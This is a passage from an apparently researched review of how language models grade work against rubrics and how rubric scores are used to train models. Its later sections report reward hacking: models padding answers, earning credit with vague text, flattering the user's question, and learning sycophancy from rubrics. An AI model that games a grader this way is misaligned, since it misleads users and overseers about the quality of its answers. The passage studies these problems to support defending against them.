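A rubric lists what counts in general, but a teacher also has to choose what to mention on a particular draft. Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, collected 564 drafts from college writing classes, with the instructors' comments. They split both instructors' and models' comments into single points and paired the most similar ones. Precision is the share of the model's points that match one of the instructor's, and recall is the share of the instructor's points that the model also made. The F1 score combines them:

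F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

None of the 74 combinations of models and settings scored above 0.4, and models generally did worse when they made more comments. For example, suppose an instructor makes 4 points. A model that makes 4 points and matches 2 of the instructor's has an F1 of 0.5. If it makes 12 points and matches 3, recall rises to 0.75 but precision falls to 0.25, and F1 drops to 0.375. The student would also have to find the 3 important points among the 12.

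This measures whether a model raises the points an instructor would put first, which is a stricter test than whether it raises faults that matter under the rubric. A point the instructor didn't make can still be valid. In a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues, described in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 often commented on aspects of student project proposals that the instructor hadn't mentioned, and a human assessor approved about 90% of those comments.

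### Teaching assistants and models

In their own study, Chen and colleagues had nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 comment on answers from 90 students in an introductory programming course, who had explained in plain English what a piece of code did. Three researchers rated the comments without knowing who had written them. They gave up to two points each for acknowledging what was correct, identifying an important error, offering guidance, not giving away the answer and using a conversational tone. This rubric covers all three properties of a good comment: it identifies a real fault, the fault matters, and the student can use the advice.

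The model averaged 8.50 out of 10. Two assistants scored higher, at 9.63 and 8.67, and the other seven ranged from 5.97 to 8.23. The model was also more consistent, scoring at least 8 on 79% of its comments, compared with 62% for the assistants. The best assistant was a co-instructor with an interest in teaching methods, who addressed every guideline in a regular format. The weakest often wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution. Experience in the course made no clear difference. Both the assistants and the model received guidelines based on the rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how much the guidelines helped. The model's comments date from late 2024, and newer models may do better.

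Essays may leave more room for human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Steiss and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's feedback on 200 school essays with that of 16 trained educators. The educators were more accurate, gave clearer directions and picked out the essential points better, while the model kept more closely to the criteria. The differences were modest, even though GPT-3.5 is an old model.

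Chen and colleagues also had o1 rate all the comments with the same detailed rubric. It rated its own comments higher than the researchers did and the assistants' comments lower. Its agreement with the researchers was weakest on whether a comment had identified an important error, with a weighted kappa of 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.44 to 0.46 between the researchers. It rated the best assistant about the same as one whose comments the researchers had given an average of only 7.03. Lin found no bias toward a grader's own model family on exam questions, but most of those questions had an official answer, unlike written comments.

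The same bias could have affected the *iRULER* results, because GPT-4.1 both proposed edits and scored the revised essays. Two English tutors scored half of the essays without knowing which feedback the students had received, and their scores closely matched the model's rubric-based scores (weighted kappa 0.88). A large bias is therefore unlikely, but the model could still have scored the group that relied most on its edits slightly too high.

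## What errors remain when a rubric is used?

A grader with a rubric can still reach the wrong verdict in two ways. It may misapply a criterion, for example by deciding that a program passes a test that it actually fails. Or it may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric is badly worded or incomplete. A better grader makes fewer mistakes applying criteria, but it follows a faulty rubric at least as faithfully as a weaker grader does.

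### Graders that favour their own work

Yes-or-no criteria leave little room for taste, yet many graders still apply them more leniently to their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models write programs for 177 coding problems and then grade all the programs, including their own. Each criterion was a test, and the grader had to say whether the program would pass it. The researchers compared these verdicts with the real test results. Counting only tests that a program failed, they calculated:

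self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that the grader passed) / (average share of other families' failures that it passed)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows seven of the twelve graders.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
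| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |

A grader can have a high ratio and still make few errors. For example, a grader that passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20. GPT-5 made few errors overall.

The cause may be misreading rather than favouritism, since a model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when grading. Pombal and colleagues tested a related explanation, that strong models make mistakes that are harder for any grader to spot. They grouped the programs by how often all twelve graders judged them correctly. In the hardest group, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1. This check doesn't rule out a misreading unique to the model that both wrote and graded the program.

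Self-preference was much weaker on simple instructions such as "no commas", where only two of the twelve ratios were clearly above 1. It returned on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria that often require judgement. The researchers had no true answers there, so they used the majority verdict of five large models. After adjusting for each grader's general severity, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own about 11 points higher.

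The main remedy tested was a majority vote among graders from five model families. On the simple instructions, the vote reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders. Most of the benefit came from including accurate graders, and less from mixing families. Having the models reason for longer didn't help.

Lin, by contrast, found no same-family preference on exam questions. One likely reason is that most of those questions came with an official answer, so the grader didn't have to rely on its own solution. Pombal and colleagues' graders had no reference answer. The two studies also used different models. Lin tested only one from each of two families, and the ratios in the table show how much individual models vary.

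The two studies also measured different things. Lin compared average scores, which hardly move when most of the work is good. Suppose answers fail 10% of the criteria, and a grader passes 20% of its own failures but only 10% of other models'. Its self-preference ratio is 2, but its own average score rises by only:

0.10 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.01

That is a difference of one percentage point, about as large as those Lin attributed to chance. Lin also measured the preference only with the full rubric, so it isn't clear whether the official answers prevented it.

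### The order and labels of the levels

A rubric's layout can change scores even when its meaning stays the same. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score chatbot responses on a five-level rubric. They listed the levels from 5 to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the share of scores that changed and the rank correlation with human scores on 2,780 responses, for the most and least stable models.

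| Layout | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: rank correlation | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | – | 0.567 | – | 0.509 |
| 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 0.584 | 46.2% | 0.522 |
| Random order | 22.6% | 0.595 | 34.9% | 0.483 |
| Letters | 18.2% | 0.563 | 30.5% | 0.484 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5% | 0.575 | 33.0% | 0.481 |

Many scores changed, mostly by one level, but agreement with people stayed about the same. The layout therefore matters little when comparing thousands of responses, but much more when a student's grade depends on one score.

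Larger models were generally more stable. Adding a reference answer labelled 5 brought scores closer to human ones for most graders, but reference answers labelled 1 to 4 tended to pull some graders' scores towards the label. The paper recommends unusual layouts, such as letters or a descending order, but the evidence is weak. Letters helped DeepSeek-V3 slightly and hurt GPT-4o slightly. The paper advises against random order, yet that order gave GPT-4o its best correlation in the table. It is safer to choose one layout, check it against human scores and use it for everyone.

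### Marks lost for informal style

A grader may still be influenced by something it was told to ignore. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, divided equally between maths, programming and essays. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, trying to keep the content the same: with grammar errors, in informal language (one maths answer ended with "boom x = 4"), and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

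Two open models graded the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt described the score levels and told the models not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. The table shows the average number of points the essays lost.

| Rewritten version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, the losses were at most 0.40 points, and only one was statistically significant. The quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording than the correctness of an equation. This also means that some essays may have lost content in the rewriting, since an argument can become less precise in slang. No independent readers confirmed that the versions were equally good.

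Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt can't prevent this bias. The instruction they tested didn't remove it, but they never graded the answers without the instruction, so it may have reduced the penalty. They tested no other remedy. Their rubric was also a general scale of correctness and completeness, and specific criteria for each essay might have reduced the effect of style on the grades.

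### Spill-over between criteria

A grader's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it sees. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared verdicts on criteria that models judged one at a time with verdicts on the same criteria judged together. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time. But the whole set of verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. That second figure sounds worse than it is, because small changes add up over a long list. With ten criteria and independent changes, the expected share is:

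0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so the changes weren't random noise. The changes were larger with longer lists of criteria. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores shifted by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Reordering the list or adding irrelevant criteria also changed verdicts.

One form of spill-over is the halo effect, in which a general impression pulls separate scores together. Psychologists have studied it in human raters since Thorndike described it in 1920. Models aren't necessarily more prone to it than people. Sunkavalli measured the effect in two sets of school essays that people and models had scored on the same traits. None of the 12 models showed a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study, using human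 ratings from a different scale, had suggested the opposite.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately to prevent interference between criteria, but this doesn't always improve accuracy. In the interference study, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), while the smaller Qwen3-8B agreed less often (72.9% against 77.3%). Related criteria can provide useful context. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference with separate judgements.

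The interference study also trained models to give the same verdicts when grading a full list of criteria as when grading each criterion alone. This made Qwen3-8B more consistent on the scientific answers, where agreement between the two methods rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. But it did not make the model more accurate on HealthBench, where agreement between its full-list verdicts and GPT-4.1's fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

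A simpler approach is to tell the grader to judge each criterion separately. The prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) forbids carrying a decision from one criterion to another. Because the instruction about style failed, it makes sense to test this rule before relying on it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, had a model rewrite stories and role-play dialogues to exploit spill-over without changing the texts' meaning, then counted how often a text's score rose by a set amount. DeepSeek-R1's story scores rose that much in 34% of cases, compared with 8% for unaltered texts, and GPT-4o-mini's in 19%, compared with 4%. The effect was weaker in the role-play dialogues, where graders deducted points for specific faults. A rewritten story may also have been slightly better than the original, which would make the bias look larger than it is.

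### An exam with both kinds of error

Misapplied criteria and a faulty rubric can combine, as they did in a Polish exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment in an invented case. The official committee marked the judgments. GPT-4o also marked them, using eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

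| Writer | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions (of 30): GPT-4o | Total (of 100): committee | Total (of 100): GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o misapplied the criterion on legal provisions, which required the judgment to rely on existing and applicable law. It gave 28 points to a judgment that cited nonexistent articles. Even with zero points for that criterion, the totals would have been 60, 62 and 57, all above the pass mark of 50.

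The exam also has a rule that a fundamental error disqualifies a candidate regardless of the total. The committee found such errors in all three judgments, but the eight criteria left this rule out. A more accurate grader could have corrected the marks for law and facts, but it would have needed the rule to fail a judgment that had enough points to pass. The study is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of the gap may differ for current graders.

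### Loopholes in the wording

Weak work can meet the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. The grant rubric described earlier gives full marks for naming an organisation and saying how it would use the results, so an applicant could get full marks by describing how a water company would use them, even if the company has never heard of the project. This can happen by accident, but writers and models can also learn to exploit the wording.

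A rubric also draws graders' attention away from anything it doesn't list. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of rubrics, say it gives graders licence to ignore whatever is left out. The *Curse of Knowledge* experiment tested this with texts rewritten to exploit gaps in the rubric. The table shows how often scores rose by the set amount for unaltered and rewritten texts.

| Grader | Stories | Role-play dialogues |
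|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% → 15% | 15% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% → 27% | 15% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% → 15% | 4% → 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% → 29% | 15% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% → 18% | 13% → 25% |

Li and colleagues attribute the better results on role-play to its precise rules for deducting points. That explanation fits the first three graders, but precise rules didn't close the loopholes for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before scoring.

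A rubric's wording can also cause accurate answers to be rejected, even when the rubric is applied perfectly. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests what models say about Taiwan's status by searching their answers for forbidden phrases. In a 1992 statement, Taiwan's government said that "one China" meant the Republic of China. An answer that reports this position in those words fails unless it also contains a phrase attributing the view to someone. Failing any one of the benchmark's ten opening questions reduces a model's total score to zero.

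### Sound work that the criteria did not foresee

A correct but unusual solution can fail criteria written for the usual one. In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade law exams, Nagl (2026) explains that German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong or penalising the same error again in later steps that depend on it. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either point.

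An alternative answer is hard to score even when the grader recognizes it. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who argues well for "no" never reaches B. Marking the student out of 10 limits the result to 40%, while leaving B out of the total, as the grant rubric does with missing documents, gives 100% for less work. Nagl recommends a separate set of steps for each foreseeable alternative, with comparable chances to earn points. An answer that follows an unforeseen path should go to the examiner.

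Reference answers can make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues used a model to rewrite stories so that they followed the reference answer's approach, DeepSeek-R1's scores rose by the set amount in 53% of cases. Although this is a reward for resemblance rather than a direct penalty for originality, it would still put an original writer at a disadvantage in a competition.

### Habits inherited from human graders

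A rubric can also reproduce biases in an institution's past grading. Nagl cites studies showing that human graders give higher marks to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. If a law school derives its criteria from past marks, the rubric may give too much weight to "professional vocabulary". A model using that rubric would then apply the preference more consistently than people did. Checking its scores against past marks wouldn't reveal the problem, because those marks reflect the same preference. The school could instead have the model grade pairs of answers that differ only in vocabulary, as Jadhav and colleagues did with style.

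A rubric can also make a habit of marking down when in doubt permanent. The prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* instructs the grader to choose the lower level in borderline cases. Under such a rule, an answer that is borderline on four of ten yes-or-no criteria loses all four points, while an even-handed grader would deduct about two. The rule makes sense for a safety check, where a false acceptance could be dangerous, but in an ordinary exam it builds in severity unrelated to the quality of the work.

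### A perfect score for a wrong conclusion

In an invented example, a student report on a tutoring programme is graded against a rubric with five criteria worth two points each. The report must state a question, describe the pupils, give average test scores before and after the programme, discuss a limitation and include a labelled chart.

The report meets all five criteria. It states that 40 pupils joined and 25 finished, and that the average score rose from 52 to 60. It mentions the small sample as a limitation and concludes that the tutoring worked. The grader correctly gives it 10 out of 10.

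But the starting average of 52 covers all 40 pupils, while the final average of 60 covers only the 25 who finished. A table in the report shows that those 25 averaged 61 at the start, so their average fell by one point. The apparent improvement came from weaker pupils dropping out. The report's evidence doesn't support its main conclusion, and the rubric has no criterion for checking whether it does.

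The teacher could add a criterion requiring the report to compare the same pupils before and after. That would catch this fault, but not a final test that was easier than the first. The teacher could also make some criteria prerequisites for others. Chen and colleagues note that adding up points can give false credit when one criterion depends on another. Here, a clear chart deserves little credit because the comparison it shows is misleading.

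### Asking about unlisted faults

A rubric can also end with an open question, such as "Does the work have a serious fault that the criteria don't cover?" The case for this is strong when a single unforeseen fault can make the work useless, as in the tutoring report, because no list can anticipate every such fault. A capable grader who is asked this question might notice that the report's two averages describe different pupils.

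An open question could bring back the unsupported fault-finding that the rubric was meant to prevent. Li and colleagues found that graders checking role-play dialogues one criterion at a time reported one or two faults when there were none, even though the criteria were detailed. An open question gives graders even more freedom. Code reviewers also rejected more correct programs when asked to explain and repair faults.

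Suppose that 5 of 100 reports have a serious fault that the rubric doesn't list. A grader finds 4 of them but also flags 10 of the 95 sound reports. If every flag means failure, 10 students with sound reports fail along with the 4 whose reports are faulty. If the flags go to a teacher instead, the teacher reads 14 reports and finds the 4 with serious faults.

Nagl suggests an open component worth up to a tenth of the points, which the grader may award only with a written reason. This could give credit for a sound solution that the rubric doesn't cover. Nagl rejects a pool of points that the grader can distribute freely, because nobody can check it, and notes that the limited version still needs testing. A tenth of the points would also be too little to penalize a decisive fault adequately, since the tutoring report would still get 9 out of 10.

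The open question should therefore trigger a human check without changing the score. The grader should quote the passages that reveal the fault and explain how the fault undermines the main conclusion, or answer "none" if it can't do both. For the tutoring report, it would have to cite the two groups of pupils and the starting average of 61. Before using the question, the teacher should try it on reports known to be sound and count how often the grader reports a fault.

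## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores?

Developers also use rubric scores to train the models that write the answers, whereas the exam researchers trained the grader. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. This works well for maths and programming, where software can check the result, and rubrics extend it to work that software can't check, such as medical advice. But training reinforces whatever earns points, even when the grader gives them by mistake, so scores that were justified before training may not be justified afterwards.

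### From criteria to a reward

In the basic version, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion. If w_i is the weight of a criterion, and c_i is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is:

r = sum(w_i c_i) / sum(w_i)

In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. The rubric gives 3 points for telling the parent to see a doctor at once, 3 for listing emergency signs, 2 for advice on feeding and 2 for explaining how to take a temperature. The model writes three answers.

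| Answer | Doctor (3) | Emergency signs (3) | Feeding (2) | Temperature (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.6 | +0.27 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7 | +1.07 |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 | −1.34 |

The last column comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method in most of these experiments. It compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

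advantage = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The grader has made no mistake, yet training most strongly reinforces B, which leaves out the advice the parent needs most.

Suppose the rubric also deducts 3 points for suggesting aspirin, which is unsafe for babies, and B suggests it. Including −3 in the basic formula would shrink the denominator from 10 to 7 and give a perfect answer a reward of 10/7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. B's reward falls to (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, and A becomes the only answer with a positive advantage.

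Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead award points for avoiding the fault:

r = (positive weights earned + sizes of negative weights avoided) / (sizes of all weights)

A now gets 9/13, and B and C get 7/13. This changes the rewards but not the advantages, because GRPO removes any shift or scaling that applies to the whole group. The two formulas train the model differently only when the limit at 0 gives a bad answer and a worse one the same reward. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by wording faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

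### The first results

These experiments often take their standards from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and then tested it on HealthBench. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each training prompt, based on a reference answer, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini graded the model's attempts.

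Training with the best rubric method led to scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training on plain ratings from 1 to 10. In this method, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, instead of marking each criterion for a program to add up. Training on a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", led to worse results than training on criteria written for each prompt.

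In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

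The reference answer accounts for much of the gain. A rubric that a model wrote without one did only 0.3 points better than a plain rating that used the reference. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the scores may partly reflect answers that fit that grader's scoring. The science evidence is more reliable because it comes from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, where the relative gain was up to 7%.

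In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model using more than 10,000 rubrics but only about 5,000 training examples. Its average score on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5. But training on creativity and empathy alone made the model worse at following strict instructions, so they trained the two kinds of skill in stages. In early runs, the model also quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, which raised its reward without real improvement.

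### How grading errors become targets

A grader that is right about most answers can still be a poor source of rewards. If it gives credit for vague sentences where the criterion requires a specific fact, training makes the model write more of them, and the grader is then wrong about a growing share of answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both graders against a panel of three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers from before training, the weak grader wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of its verdicts, and the strong grader in 4.8%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

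| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the newly gained credit was undeserved. Part of the rise in this share may have occurred because the model had run out of real improvements, leaving errors to make up more of the new credit. But the answers also got worse. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

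The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 53,447 cases in which the grader gave undeserved credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of the requirement, such as giving a drug's dose when the criterion required its dose and side effects. In 35%, the answer only implied what was required or didn't fully support it, and in 29% it gave a related idea or mentioned the topic only in general terms. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

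In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on GPT-4o-mini's scores and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. At first both graders' scores rose. On difficult HealthBench questions, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. A fixed difference in severity between the graders wouldn't make one score fall while the other rose. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

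### When the criteria are the problem

The tutoring report, which involved no training, showed that a better grader can't correct a rubric that leaves out important faults. Training adds a steady incentive to exploit such gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers before and after medical training that used the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

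Of the criteria's total weight, 90.2% was for including particular content or formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider before acting, which a model can satisfy by adding the same sentence to every answer. HealthBench's physicians also put most of the weight, 76.1%, on the presence of content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong.

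*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also attributes the problem to how the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each conversation and resembles the training rubrics. The other, which they kept out of training, contains consensus criteria that physicians wrote about the main decision, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. The table shows the results of changing the reward.

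| Reward used in training | Conversation-specific criteria | Physicians' consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

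With a weighted sum, the score on the first set rose by 5.5 points while the score on the second fell by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore increase its reward by replacing the most important advice with a mention of something minor.

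Grouping the criteria reduces this incentive because an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group could contain the criteria on the doctor and the emergency signs, and the other those on feeding and temperature. A would still get 0.6, but B would drop to 0.4 because it fails the first group. The failure clauses go further by cancelling a group's points for a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. The group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by meeting another. Even the best version recovered less than 40% of the loss.

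Giving one overall score worked about as well, which agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' result. The earlier advice to let a program calculate the total therefore suits grading finished work better than training, where a fixed number of points for each criterion is easier to exploit.

The untrained model is also an imperfect standard. Its cautious answers did well on the consensus criteria but failed most of the specific ones. A model, not physicians, applied both sets of criteria. The effect of training also varied by subject. Similar measures fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two graders without a rubric both preferred the trained model's writing. In science, however, one preferred the untrained model's answers in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so a grader without a rubric isn't a dependable check on its own.

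Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model using expert-written criteria for following instructions, about seven per prompt. Its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and its answers became 33% shorter. They also used those 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

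### Vetoes, revisions and random omissions

Huang and colleagues looked through answers with suspiciously high rewards and found two recurring tricks, praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. They added a check that gave any such answer a reward of zero. *CARE* (2026) writes this kind of veto as a product:

r_veto = r × v₁ × v₂ × …

Each v is 1 if the answer passes a check for a known trick and 0 if it fails, so failing one check reduces the whole reward to 0. This means a good answer gets no reward if a check wrongly fails it. Huang and colleagues' prompt therefore includes harmless near misses, such as a sentence that calls artificial intelligence an interesting field, which praises the subject but not the question. They credit the veto with longer and more stable training, but they didn't measure its separate effect on quality.

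A veto works only against tricks that someone has already found. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps some criteria fixed and has a model revise the others during training. It also records lessons, for instance that a criterion for wit had encouraged sarcasm. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair weak criteria before training begins. Both approaches depend on spotting the weakness, and frequent revisions can make training unstable. The *AMARIS* prompt therefore discourages drastic changes while training is going well.

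Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, needs no list of tricks. At each step it ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time. It ignores the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, which keeps the answers' rewards comparable. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%, perhaps because it rewarded the exploited criteria even more.

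Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Without any defence, scores peaked at 31.2% and 67.5% during training, both higher than dropout's later averages. Stopping at the peak would therefore have worked better than training on with dropout, especially in science. The peak is hard to find because the training grader's score keeps rising after it. Claude's verdicts revealed it but cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini's. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model itself. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

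Developers can also look for problems in the scores that make up the total. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into dimensions of quality and found that some dimension scores fell steadily while the total rose. To fix this, they compared answers separately within each dimension, so that a dimension with many criteria couldn't dominate the reward. Dimension scores can't reveal a fault that no dimension covers, so they also inferred missing dimensions from overall preferences between answers.

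### Can a rubric teach sycophancy?

A rubric can also reward a habit its author didn't intend to teach. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested for this using 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one that emphasized it and one that favoured its opposite. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B on each rubric for 1,000 steps.

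The study measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. Models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubric and 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral grader. Models trained to emphasize the value had a higher rate than their opposites for all 20 values. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. The largest gap was for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

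Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy almost explicitly. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". In such cases the model learned what the rubric rewarded, and Claude had made the mistake earlier, when it turned a reasonable value into criteria. Someone who read the rubric before training could have caught it.

The researchers also chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions, so emphasizing a value doesn't generally make a model more sycophantic. The experiment used one small model, and its main measure doesn't show whether the opposite rubrics made models challenge sound claims more often. A developer who replaces a supportive rubric with a sceptical one would need to test for that too, since a model trained to disagree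 could make the false rejections that a rubric is supposed to prevent.
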